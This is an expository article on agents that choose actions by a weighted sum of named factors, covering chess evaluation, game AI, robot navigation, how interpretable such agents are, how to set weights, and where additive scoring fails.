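# Agents that choose actions by a weighted sum of named factors, and how far they can be understood

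## How a weighted-sum agent chooses

A weighted-sum agent is a program that scores every action open to it on a few named quantities, multiplies each score by a fixed number, adds up the products and takes the action with the highest total. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) designed a chess player around this idea in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, and programmers have since used it, or something close to it, for video-game characters and mobile robots. It appeals to people who have to answer for a machine's decisions because a whole decision fits into a few lines of arithmetic that use ordinary words such as speed and safety. People disagree about how much those words help them understand the agent.

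### The rule and an example

A *factor* is a named quantity on which every available action gets a score. A *weight* is the fixed number that multiplies a factor's score. The product of the two, for one action, is the factor's *contribution*, and the contributions of all the factors add up to the action's *total*. Write fᵢ(a) for the score of action a on factor i, and wᵢ for the weight of that factor. Then

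total(a) = w₁f₁(a) + w₂f₂(a) + … + wₙfₙ(a)

and the agent takes whichever action a makes this number largest.

Suppose a delivery robot is at a kerb with a parcel and can drive along the road, use the footpath or wait. Its designer has given speed a weight of 5, safety 8 and battery 2. Each action is scored from 0 to 1 on each factor. Higher is always better, so a high battery score means the action uses little charge.

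| Action | Speed (weight 5) | Safety (weight 8) | Battery (weight 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 | 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 8.7 |
| Footpath | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 10.9 |
| Wait | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 8 × 1.0 = 8.0 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 10.3 |

The robot takes the footpath, even though it isn't the best option on any of the three factors. The road is faster, and waiting is both safer and easier on the battery. The safest action can lose despite the large weight on safety, because the weights determine how much of a gain in one factor makes up for a loss in another. With these numbers, a loss of 0.1 in safety lowers the score by 0.8 points, and a gain of 0.16 in speed raises it by the same amount.

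The rule does not specify how to obtain the scores or which actions to list. It also needs a way to break ties when two actions share the highest total. In that case, Shannon let his machine play any of the best moves.

### Chess pieces, household needs and moving robots

Shannon's formula scores a chess position by adding up weighted points for each side and subtracting Black's total from White's. A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. The king is worth 200, more than everything else combined, so losing it outweighs any other consideration. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn (all weaknesses in the pawn formation) subtracts half a point from its side's total, and each available legal move (mobility) adds a tenth of a point. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates and offered the formula only as an illustration.

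A machine that looks one move ahead tries each legal move, applies the formula to the resulting position, and plays the move with the highest value. This is the choice rule again, with the piece values as weights and the counts in that position as factor scores. Suppose White can win a pawn, but the capture leaves White with one more isolated pawn and six fewer legal moves. The capture changes the total by 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the machine will choose a quiet move that leaves the total unchanged over the capture.

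Shannon saw that a machine looking only one move ahead would blunder. In the middle of an exchange of queens, the formula scores White as a queen ahead because Black has not yet recaptured. He therefore added search. For each possible move, the machine finds the Black reply that lowers the value most, then picks the move that leaves the highest value after that reply. The weights stay the same, but the total that decides the move now comes from a later position, so anyone who wants to understand the decision has to follow the search as well.

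Chess programmers have since turned to neural networks. Stockfish, a free chess engine, has relied on them to evaluate positions since version 16.1, when its developers removed the last of its handcrafted evaluation. By version 18, Stockfish outplayed every human even on old hardware. In that version, the developers added inputs to the network that mark which pieces are under threat.

In The Sims, a computer game about running a household, a character's needs play the role that pieces played for Shannon. *Some notes on programming objects in The Sims* (Forbus and Wright, 2001) lists nine: energy, comfort, hunger, hygiene, bladder, room, social, fun and mood. Every object "advertises" what it can do for each need. A toilet advertises up to 70 points for bladder, and feeding the fish in the aquarium advertises between 1 and 11 for fun, depending on how playful the character is. When no player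 is directing it, a character picks the behaviour that maximises its current happiness from all those the objects offer.

*“Find Best Action” Primitive* (Doornbos, 1997), an early design note from Maxis, the game's developer, gives the arithmetic behind "happiness". The program computes the character's happiness with and without the advertised gains and takes the difference as the action's score. Happiness is an average over the needs, but each need stops counting above a cut-off, so a meal adds nothing to a well-fed character's score. The program then divides the score by one plus the distance times a damping number. With damping of 0.1, a gain of 20 points at a distance of 10 counts as 10.

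This is a sum over named needs, but the cut-off and the distance keep it from being a strict weighted sum. Folding both into the factor scores would restore the strict form, but the number called hunger would then stand for more than its name suggests. It would mean something like "hunger that a meal over there would usefully relieve, reduced according to the length of the walk".

Forbus and Wright also describe what happens when one object scores too well. They built a Joy Booth, which advertises strongly on social, fun and mood. Characters used it so much that their friendships weakened and they lost sleep, and with early versions they kept using it until they collapsed. The rule was working correctly, because the booth offered the highest total each time a character chose what to do.

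Game programmers call this family of methods utility AI. Dill's *Dual-Utility Reasoning* describes the common idea as calculating how good each option is at the moment of decision and basing the choice on that number, whereas older methods work through a series of yes-or-no questions. The weighted sum is the simplest member of the family. Other members may pass the scores through response curves, so that a character's urge to flee rises steeply as its health runs low, or pick the action at random with better odds for higher scores. *Improving AI Decision Modeling Through Utility Theory*, GDC Vault's record of a talk to game developers, covers both techniques. If the delivery robot picked its action with odds proportional to the totals, it would take the footpath about 36% of the time, wait 34% and drive down the road 29%, and such unpredictability is less welcome in a robot near traffic than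 in a game.

The method takes little computation. *5000 Characters at Video Frame Rate using Declarative Programming* (Hill and Horswill, 2024) describes a simulated state fair with 367 locations and 5,000 visitors, each with six needs. It ran on a laptop at 60 frames a second or better for 95% of frames. The simulation uses a simplified version of the method, in which each action serves only one need, so scoring it requires no sum, and every score includes a little random noise.

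Robotics supplies the closest relative of the delivery robot. In the dynamic window approach, which Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996), in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, tested on a robot called RHINO, the machine repeatedly chooses a forward speed and a turning rate. It takes the pair that maximises a combination of progress towards the goal, forward velocity and distance to the next obstacle. The software guide *Dynamic Window Approach* gives the usual form:

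G = α · heading + β · clearance + γ · velocity

where α, β and γ are the weights. Before it scores anything, the robot discards every velocity from which it could not stop in time. Such a filter is different in kind from a heavy weight, since no amount of speed can buy back an action that never reaches the sum. RHINO drove safely among people at up to 95 centimetres a second. Almost three decades later Dobrevski and Skočaj (2024), in *Dynamic Adaptive Dynamic Window Approach*, still counted the method among the most common ones for local navigation, and complained that it depends heavily on how someone has set the parameters.

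### Systems that look similar

People often say a neural network weighs speed against safety when they mean that its designers trained it on a reward that combines the two. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward may be a weighted sum, with weights of 5 for speed, 8 for safety and 2 for battery, as before. Training uses that sum to produce a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. For complex problems, the policy is usually a neural network. The trained robot may turn onto the footpath without computing a safety contribution of 7.2. It may instead have learnt to follow hedges because doing so led to high reward in training.

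Fitting a weighted sum to the network's choices afterwards does not turn the network into a weighted-sum agent, because the fitted sum is a separate model that imitates the network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that even a near-perfect imitation may use quite different inputs.

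Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same distinction between policies that a reader can understand from their form and surrogates learned to explain an opaque policy. The survey covers literature up to 2024 and includes 88 works on interpretable policies, of which 54 learn a readable policy directly and 34 build a surrogate. Most of these works use forms other than a weighted sum. Only six of the 88 express the policy as an equation of any kind, while 27 use decision trees.

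A linear formula over raw sensor readings is hard to interpret because the readings have no meaningful names. Suppose a robot scores each direction as 0.31 times reading 17 minus 1.2 times reading 42, where each reading is the brightness of one point in a camera image. The robot does choose by this sum, and the arithmetic is even shorter than the delivery robot's. But a person can redo the calculation and still have no idea what the robot is trading off against what.

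### Two meanings of "interpretable"

The sensor formula is easy to calculate but hard to make sense of. Researchers have separate words for these two properties, *simulatability* and *decomposability*, and both go back to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Simulatability is how well a person can work out what the agent will do from its description and the situation. In Lipton's version, someone with the inputs and parameters should be able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and intermediate number has a meaning that one can state by itself. Lipton adds that this rules out models with anonymous inputs, so the sensor formula, with inputs like reading 17 and reading 42, is not decomposable.

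The delivery robot appears to have both properties. A person can reproduce its choice with nine multiplications, six additions and a comparison of three totals, and every number in the table has a heading. If the robot had 400 named factors, each number would keep its meaning, but nobody could follow the whole calculation by hand. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is a subjective standard, and he denies that linear models are interpretable by nature, partly because of their size.

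*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a taxonomy of the field, treats any simulatable model as decomposable too. The sensor formula is a counterexample if simulating a model only means getting the right answer, but the taxonomy's definition evidently requires more, since a person must be able to think and reason about the model as a whole. Separate definitions are more useful for judging an agent because they call for different tests, and a person might pass one and fail the other. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey built on this distinction. It measured simulatability by asking people to pick a formula's output from several options, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by whether a human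 can inspect the whole and calculate its output, and by whether the parts can be analyzed separately.

The case for weighted-sum agents rests on Rudin's claim that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". Rudin is writing about predictions in medicine and criminal justice, but the claim applies directly to these agents. The table of contributions shows the calculation the robot used to make its decision, so nobody has to trust the accuracy of a second model to explain it. A reader who disagrees with the choice can point to the number that produced it.

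Someone who reads "safety" or "mobility" as a column heading is likely to have a subtler concept in mind than the one the machine uses. The footpath's safety score of 0.9 might have come from accident records, a camera that counts pedestrians, or the designer's guess, and the agent would compute the sum the same way in each case. Chess programs had this problem from the start. To a strong player, mobility means that the pieces have useful things to do, but Shannon suggested measuring it by the number of legal moves, including pointless ones. *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), a paper from a London symposium, observes that skilled players' concepts are subtle and complex, and that a programmer has to reduce them to their simplest form.

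## Choosing the factors and setting the weights

The designer of a weighted-sum agent has to make the same kind of reduction when choosing its factors, before setting any weights. People are good at choosing factors. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, cites a study in which doctors knew what to look for but combined it badly. They examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their codings did predict survival.

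### Factors that people can name and tell apart

A factor can have an English name and still be hard to understand. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with child-welfare screeners, the social workers who decide whether to investigate a report of possible abuse. A linear model with more than 400 inputs gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, and the screeners could see how much each input contributed. People had designed every input by hand and described it in ordinary language, yet most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the inputs. Wordings such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE" confused them, and one expert could not see why missing birth dates for two parents should lower a child's risk score.

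From this project and four others, Zytek and colleagues drew up a list of properties that a factor may need. These are the ones that matter most to the people who use a model, with examples for the delivery robot:

| Property | A factor has it when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | its name uses words the user knows | "Battery", not "x12" |
| Human-worded | its name follows the user's own way of speaking | "Charge saved", since a high score means low use |
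| Understandable | it refers to something real that the user can reason about | Near misses per thousand trips, not the logarithm of that number |
| Meaningful | the user has reason to think it bears on the result | Traffic speed, not the colour of the kerb |
| Trackable | the user can trace its value to the raw data | A link from the safety score to the trip log |
| Simulatable | the user can recompute its value from the raw data | The formula that turns the log into the score |

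The last property is simulatability, applied to one factor instead of the whole agent. The robot's safety score is readable but lacks the last two properties, because nobody can tell where its value of 0.9 came from. The number of near misses per thousand trips would have both, though it covers less than most people mean by safety.

The list is based on the team's experience, not on an experiment that varied one property at a time. Their users also had different needs. Doctors found a patient's original pulse signal more useful than the average heart rate. The screeners had too much data, so Zytek and colleagues suggest adding up the separate counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals.

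Merging related measures also prevents double counting. Suppose the robot's designer adds a fourth factor, distance from traffic, with a weight of 8, and each action gets the same score on it as on safety. The totals become 11.9 for the road, 18.1 for the footpath and 18.3 for waiting, so the robot waits. It now behaves as if safety had a weight of 16, although its documentation lists a weight of 8.

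In the 1970s, two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, helped Denver choose a bullet for its police. According to Dawes, the policymakers cared about how well a bullet stopped someone from firing back, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. They could not agree on weights, so the researchers proposed equal ones. But the ballistics experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights in effect gave two thirds of the total to a single physical property of the bullet. The city may have wanted that, since hurting a suspect and hurting a bystander are separate harms, but nobody could have seen it from the words "equal weights".

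Two factors can be correlated and still be distinct. Safe routes may tend to be slow, for example, but people will still care about both safety and speed. The British government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) advises analysts to keep correlated criteria unless performance on one directly influences performance on the other. It also tells them to watch for people who say that their score for an option on one criterion depends on another criterion. That answer may mean the factors lack additive independence, the condition under which a plain sum can represent what people want.

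### Scales come before weights

Suppose the safety scores of the robot's three actions run only from 0.4 to 1.0, and the battery scores from 0.5 to 0.9. To use the full scale, an engineer gives the worst available action 0 and the best 1 on each of these factors, and leaves the speed scores and all three weights unchanged.

| Action | Speed (weight 5) | Safety, rescaled (weight 8) | Battery, rescaled (weight 2) | Total |
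|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 | 8 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 4.5 |
| Footpath | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 8 × 0.833 = 6.7 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 9.7 |
| Wait | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 8 × 1 = 8.0 | 2 × 1 = 2.0 | 10.5 |

The robot now waits, although neither the streets nor the weights have changed. Stretching the safety scale made the same actual difference in safety count 1.67 times as much as before. The same actual difference in battery use now counts 2.5 times as much.

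The engineer can undo this by shrinking the weights to match, to 4.8 for safety (8 × 0.6) and 0.8 for battery (2 × 0.4). The totals are then 4.5, 6.7 and 6.1. Each is 4.2 lower than in the original table, so the gaps between them are the same and the robot goes back to the footpath. Speed, at 5, now has the largest weight, but the robot makes exactly the same choices as it did originally. A weight has meaning only relative to the scale of its factor, so someone who compared only the weights would wrongly conclude that the robot used to put safety first and now puts speed first.

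For this reason decision analysts ask people about a factor's *swing*, the move from its worst level to its best, rather than how important the factor is. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call the latter "an inadequately defined question". In the British guide's example, a family choosing a car may care a great deal about safety, but if the cars on its list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it hardly helps the family choose between them.

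For the robot, an interviewer would describe an action that is as slow as waiting and as dangerous and hard on the battery as the road, then ask which one factor the designer would most like to move from worst to best. If the answer is safety, that swing gets 100 points, and the designer rates the other swings against it, giving 50 to one that is worth half as much. Answers of 100 for safety, 83 for speed and 17 for battery would reproduce the original robot. Over the range of these three actions, the safety swing is worth only 1.2 times the speed swing, although the robot's weights of 8 for safety and 5 for speed make safety look 1.6 times as important.

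When a group has to agree, Parnell and Trainor have each member spread 100 points over the factors, ask the people with the most unusual answers to explain them, and repeat the vote until everyone accepts the same order. They then average the members' points. They report that their students say they understand swing weights, but return to the older habit of weighting by importance as soon as they meet a factor they think they understand.

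The guide's procedure sets each scale by the best and worst available options, which suits a committee that decides once. But a robot decides repeatedly, and if it recalculates the scales each time, an option that it would never take can change its choice. Suppose the rescaled example also includes a muddy track with a speed of 0.3 and the lowest possible scores, 0, for safety and battery. The track's total is only 1.5, but including it stretches the safety and battery scales downwards. The footpath's total rises to 11.0 while waiting stays at 10.5, so the robot takes the footpath instead of waiting. A designer can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale once, over the whole range of situations that the robot will meet, and asking about swings over that range.

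Interviews don't yield exact weights, so it helps to check how far each weight could move before the choice changes. In the guide's example, option A leads option C by 85 to 78.5. Raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60% and lowering two others by 5 percentage points each puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. The original robot's choice is less sensitive to its weights. If only one weight changes, it still takes the footpath for any speed weight between 3.5 and 10.5, or any safety weight between 3.6 and 14.

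### Asking, fitting or weighting equally

A designer can infer the weights from choices people have already made, instead of asking people for them. Taking the footpath scores 0.4 higher than waiting on speed, but 0.1 lower on safety and 0.3 lower on battery. If an experienced courier takes the footpath, 0.4 times that courier's speed weight must be more than 0.1 times their safety weight plus 0.3 times their battery weight. A few hundred such choices can narrow the range of possible weights a good deal.

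People are not perfectly consistent, so the usual method does not require every such inequality to hold. It assumes that a person picks action a over action b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(total(a) − total(b)))

and finds the weights that make the recorded choices most likely. The result will include the couriers' bad habits along with their good sense. It can also pick up accidents of presentation: Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, who used language models as the respondents, found that the choices depended largely on which option came first.

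The third method is to put the factors on a common scale and give them all the same weight. Dawes's paper is famous for showing how well this can work. Dawes called a linear model *proper* if its weights are those that best predict the outcome, and *improper* if they come from somewhere else, such as intuition or a random draw. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes, where 1 would be perfect.

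| Task | Human judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Value of an ellipse | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

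The model of the judges is a weighted sum fitted to the judges' predictions. The random column shows the average result from 10,000 sets of random weights for each task, with only the direction of each factor fixed in advance by Dawes and his colleague Corrigan. The judges themselves came last or tied for last in every row. Equal weights beat the model of the judges in every task, even the ellipse task, where the experimenters had computed the true values by multiplying pairs of factors rather than adding them.

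Fitted weights beat equal weights only in the psychiatric task, which had 861 patients for 11 test scores, or 78 patients per factor. The grade studies had 90 students for 10 factors, or 9 per factor. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per factor to beat equal weights on new cases. The rule is rough, since equal weights still won in the teachers' ratings task, which had about 18 students per factor for fitting.

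These results have two causes. First, small samples give poor estimates of the weights. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that equal weights can do better than estimated ones when the errors in the estimates are larger than the true differences in importance. Second, weights near the best ones give almost the same results, which Dawes calls a flat maximum. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80.

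Dawes adds that this seems to hold as long as the factors are not negatively correlated, but an agent's factors can be. Good students tend to have both high grades and high test scores, whereas faster routes tend to be less safe. Across the robot's three actions, speed and safety correlate at −0.93. With equal weights, the footpath and waiting tie at 2.0 on the original scales, but waiting wins by 2.0 to 1.6 if the designer stretches all three scales to run from worst to best. The choice of weights matters most when the factors conflict, which is also when people most want to know the weights.

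Dawes could also check every prediction against an outcome. A designer who wants to predict accidents can do the same, but can't learn from records of past trips how much delay a given reduction in accidents is worth. Setting equal weights is one way to answer that question, and someone has to justify it like any other choice of weights.

Statisticians have disagreed about how often equal weights help, even in prediction. According to *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019), Wainer claimed in the 1970s that they help in almost any circumstance, and Pruzek and Frederick replied that this was true only in very limited situations. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) compared weights of plus or minus 1 with small, computer-optimised whole-number weights on six datasets, allowing at most five factors. One measure was the chance that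 a case with the outcome scores higher than a case without it. The two methods were nearly equal at predicting whether released prisoners would be rearrested (0.698 and 0.699), but at spotting spam the simple weights reached 0.861 and the optimised weights 0.928.

The simple weights did much worse when Ustun and Rudin turned scores into probabilities. On the rearrest data, the predicted risk was off by an average of 21.8 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the optimised weights. This error is acceptable in an agent that only needs to find the highest total, provided nobody presents its totals to users as probabilities.

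### What a fitted weight can hide

Fitted weights are harder to read than weights that a designer has set by hand. Suppose the delivery company asks supervisors to rate a few hundred past trips and fits weights to their ratings. Two of the factors are safety and pavement width. Safety correlates with the ratings at 0.6, width correlates with them at 0.4, and the two factors correlate with each other at 0.8. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, give the standard formula for two fitted weights when every variable is on a common scale:

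w₁ = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)  and  w₂ = (r₂ − r₁r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two factors with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. For the delivery company,

safety: (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.78
width: (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.64) = −0.22

Trips on wide pavements got better ratings, but width has a negative weight, −0.22, because the weight compares routes that are equally safe. Among those, routes with wider pavements got slightly lower ratings, perhaps because they were more crowded. The weight does not mean that supervisors dislike wide pavements. A small change in the data could also reverse its sign. If the correlation between width and the ratings had been 0.5 instead of 0.4, the weight would have been +0.06.

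A factor can even get a large weight when it has nothing to do with the outcome. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. The following example uses the two-factor model in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, which goes back to a 2014 paper by Haufe and others. A camera estimates how hazardous a route is, but glare inflates its reading, so that the reading equals hazard plus glare. A small light sensor measures a tenth of the glare and nothing else. Glare is just as common on dangerous routes as on safe ones. The best formula is

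hazard = camera reading − 10 × light reading

With a hazard of 4 and glare of 3, the camera reads 7, the light sensor reads 0.3, and the formula returns 7 − 10 × 0.3 = 4. A person who saw only the weights, 1 and −10, would conclude that bright routes are much less hazardous, although light and hazard are unrelated. The second weight is large partly because the light sensor's readings are small. If hazard and glare vary equally, putting both readings on a common scale changes the weights to 1.4 and −1.0, but the irrelevant factor still has a large weight.

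Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general criticism in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They argue that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data came about. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. Similarly, in hiring, a weight on a candidate's sex might mean that the model uses sex to predict performance, or that it removes the effect of sex from some other measure. Cutting the number of factors helps a reader, but some of the remaining ones may still be suppressors, like age in the medical example.

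Despite this criticism, the weights still describe exactly how the agent calculates. If the light reading alone rises by 0.1, the estimate falls by 1. It is a mistake, though, to read the weights as facts about roads or diseases, or about what the supervisors valued. Readers are less likely to make this mistake with weights that a designer chose by hand, because the designer did not derive them from correlations.

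One remedy is to publish a second number beside each weight. The Pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues recommend, relates the fitted formula's output to each factor by itself. It gives the light sensor 0 and pavement width −0.22 + 0.8 × 0.78 = 0.40, a positive number that agrees with the original correlation. With both numbers, a reader can see that wide pavements go with high totals and that widening a pavement, with safety held fixed, would lower the total slightly.

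### Sign constraints and small whole numbers

A designer can also forbid weights that make no sense to the people who will use the score. Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, searches for the best weighted sum that follows rules set in advance: each weight is a whole number from −5 to 5, only a few factors may have a weight, and chosen factors may have only positive or only negative weights. Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital to build a score for seizures in intensive care, using 5,427 recordings of patients' brain activity. The rules prevented past seizures from lowering the predicted risk, whatever the correlations in the data.

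Such a rule may worsen the formula's predictions slightly or severely. If the delivery company requires a weight of at least zero for pavement width, the fit sets that weight to zero, and the formula accounts for 36% of the variation in the ratings instead of 38%. If the company removes the light sensor because light seems irrelevant to hazard, the share drops from 100% to 50%. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* lists better prediction among the reasons for keeping suppressors in a model. A designer should therefore find out what an odd weight contributes before banning it.

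Small whole numbers make the sum easy to do by hand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a screening score for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if it is at least 40, and −6 for being female. Anyone with more than 1 point screens positive. A 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure scores 2, and a doctor can see at once that without the high blood pressure she would score −2. The factors are simple too, because each is either true or false of a patient. The robot's weights are also whole numbers, but its sum is harder to do by hand because its factors can be fractions, which means multiplying 8 by 0.833, for example.

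The obvious way to get whole-number weights, fitting ordinary weights and rounding them, can remove useful factors. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a model whose weights are 5.3, 6.1 and a long series of values around 0.3 or less. Rounding keeps the first two factors and removes all the others, which together may have mattered a lot. In Ustun and Rudin's tests, rounding the weights of a model that predicted responses to marketing calls left no factors at all, so everybody got the same score. RiskSLIM, which searches for good whole numbers directly, gave the most accurate probabilities on five of the six datasets.

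Researchers are still looking for shorter scores. In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) report competitive accuracy on classification tasks with, on average, 60% fewer scoring rules than AutoScore, an established method. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) sets the whole-number weights to maximize the net benefit of the resulting decisions, and it too lets the designer require a positive weight for a factor known to raise the risk.

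*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) warns that whole-number weights alone do not make a score ready for use. The seizure score had six items worth 1 or 2 points each, so the addition was easy, but a doctor might have to check many patterns in the recording to fill in a single item. The hospital asked for a version with at most four inputs and tighter limits on what each could contain. Ustun and Rudin could tell the hospital that this version had a 0.801 chance of ranking a patient who would have a seizure above one who would not, down from 0.819.

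## Deciding whether a weighted sum suits the task

If no weighted sum can represent a task, fitting the weights carefully won't help. Using a weighted sum means assuming that a gain in one factor is worth the same whatever the levels of the others, and that enough of one factor makes up for any loss in another. Both assumptions are false for some ordinary tasks.

### What adding assumes

Suppose the delivery robot is carrying soup, and its two factors are speed and the soup's condition on arrival. A quick delivery is worth a good deal if the soup is still in the bowl and nothing if it has spilled. A customer might value the four extreme outcomes like this:

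| | Soup intact | Soup spilled |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Slow | 6 | 0 |

Speed adds 4 points in the first column and nothing in the second. A weighted sum has to add the same amount in both, so no pair of weights reproduces the table.

*Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976) made *additive independence* the standard name for the missing condition. Two factors have it if a person's preferences between gambles depend only on the chances of each factor's levels, not on which levels occur together. A choice between two coin tosses can test whether this holds for the customer. The first toss gives either fast delivery with the soup intact or slow delivery with it spilled. The second gives either fast delivery with the soup spilled or slow delivery with it intact. Both offer an even chance of fast delivery and an even chance of intact soup, so under additive independence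 the customer would not care which toss to take. But in the table, the first toss is worth 5 on average and the second only 3.

This test is stricter than some agents need. When outcomes are certain, only the ranking matters, and changing the scale of the factors can sometimes let a sum produce the right ranking. A buyer who ranks rugs by area is multiplying length by width, but adding the logarithms of length and width gives the same order. A plain sum may also be close enough, as it was with equal weights in Dawes's ellipse task. But a weighted-sum agent only picks the option with the highest sum, and a high correlation over all the ellipses does not guarantee that this option is the best one.

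The second assumption, *compensation*, causes more trouble for safety. With the robot's original weights, moving from the worst safety score to the best adds 8 points, while speed and battery together can add at most 7. The robot will therefore never give up all of its safety for the other two, although speed alone can make up for losing half of it. Suppose the designer adds a fourth factor, customer rating, with a weight of 3. At a level crossing with the barrier down, driving through might score 0 on safety and 1 on everything else, for a total of 10, while waiting might score 1 on safety and 0 on everything else, for a total of 8. The robot would then drive in front of the train, even though the weight on safety hasn't changed.

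A weight as large as the one Shannon gave the king would prevent this, but the designer has to recheck it whenever they add a factor.

### The balanced option that no weights select

A sum can also overlook a sensible compromise. Suppose three routes score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on speed and safety. With positive weights w₁ and w₂, their totals are w₁, w₂ and 0.45(w₁ + w₂). The larger of two numbers is never below their average, so

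max(w₁, w₂) ≥ 0.5(w₁ + w₂) > 0.45(w₁ + w₂)

and one of the extreme routes always beats the balanced one. Yet neither extreme route is better than it on both factors. Economists would call the balanced route *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on every factor and better on at least one. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models, makes the same argument with an option at (0.49, 0.49). At (0.5, 0.5) the middle route could only tie, and only with equal weights. At (0.6, 0.6) it would win as long as neither weight made up more than 60% of the two together.

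A graph with one factor on each axis shows the reason. All points with the same total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Moving the line outwards until it touches the last available option gives the highest total. That option can be at a corner that sticks out, but not in a dent between corners. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, gave the geometrical argument for engineering design, where people often vary the weights to generate a range of designs. They also showed that evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced designs even when there is no dent. A designer who tries the robot at ten settings of the speed weight may see much the same behaviour each time and conclude that no intermediate behaviour exists.

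Rejecting the compromise route is sometimes right. Tossing a coin between the two extreme routes gives an average of 0.5 on each factor, which is better than the compromise's 0.45. This mixture is the better policy if the robot makes thousands of trips and only the averages matter, but not if every trip has to be tolerable by itself, because the fast trips are still unsafe. An ordinary weighted-sum agent doesn't mix its choices, however. Unless the weights are equal, it takes the same extreme route every time.

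### Repairs and their cost in legibility

Several changes to the rule let the balanced route win. The table shows their totals when both factors have equal weight.

| Rule | Fast (1, 0) | Safe (0, 1) | Balanced (0.45, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Sum, with a minimum of 0.3 on each factor | excluded | excluded | 0.90 |
| Sum of square roots | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
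| Sum plus product | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Largest shortfall from 1 (lowest wins) | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

A hard limit, like RHINO's filter on unsafe speeds, is the easiest to explain because it can be stated in one sentence, such as "never below 0.3 on safety". *Optimization Toolbox*, an old guide to the MATLAB software, describes a more thorough version in which the designer optimises one main objective and turns all the others into limits. The drawback is that a limit of 0.3 rejects a route scoring 0.29 and accepts one scoring 0.31, though their scores barely differ. The designer also has to decide what the robot does when every action fails the limit.

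Response curves, such as the square root in the table, keep the contributions separate, so a reader can still add them up. But the reader now needs the curves as well as the weights to tell how much of one factor makes up for a loss in another. Raising the speed score from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.32 to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.05. A curve also can't fix the problem in the soup example, because it applies to one factor at a time, so a given speed still adds the same amount whether or not the bowl is empty.

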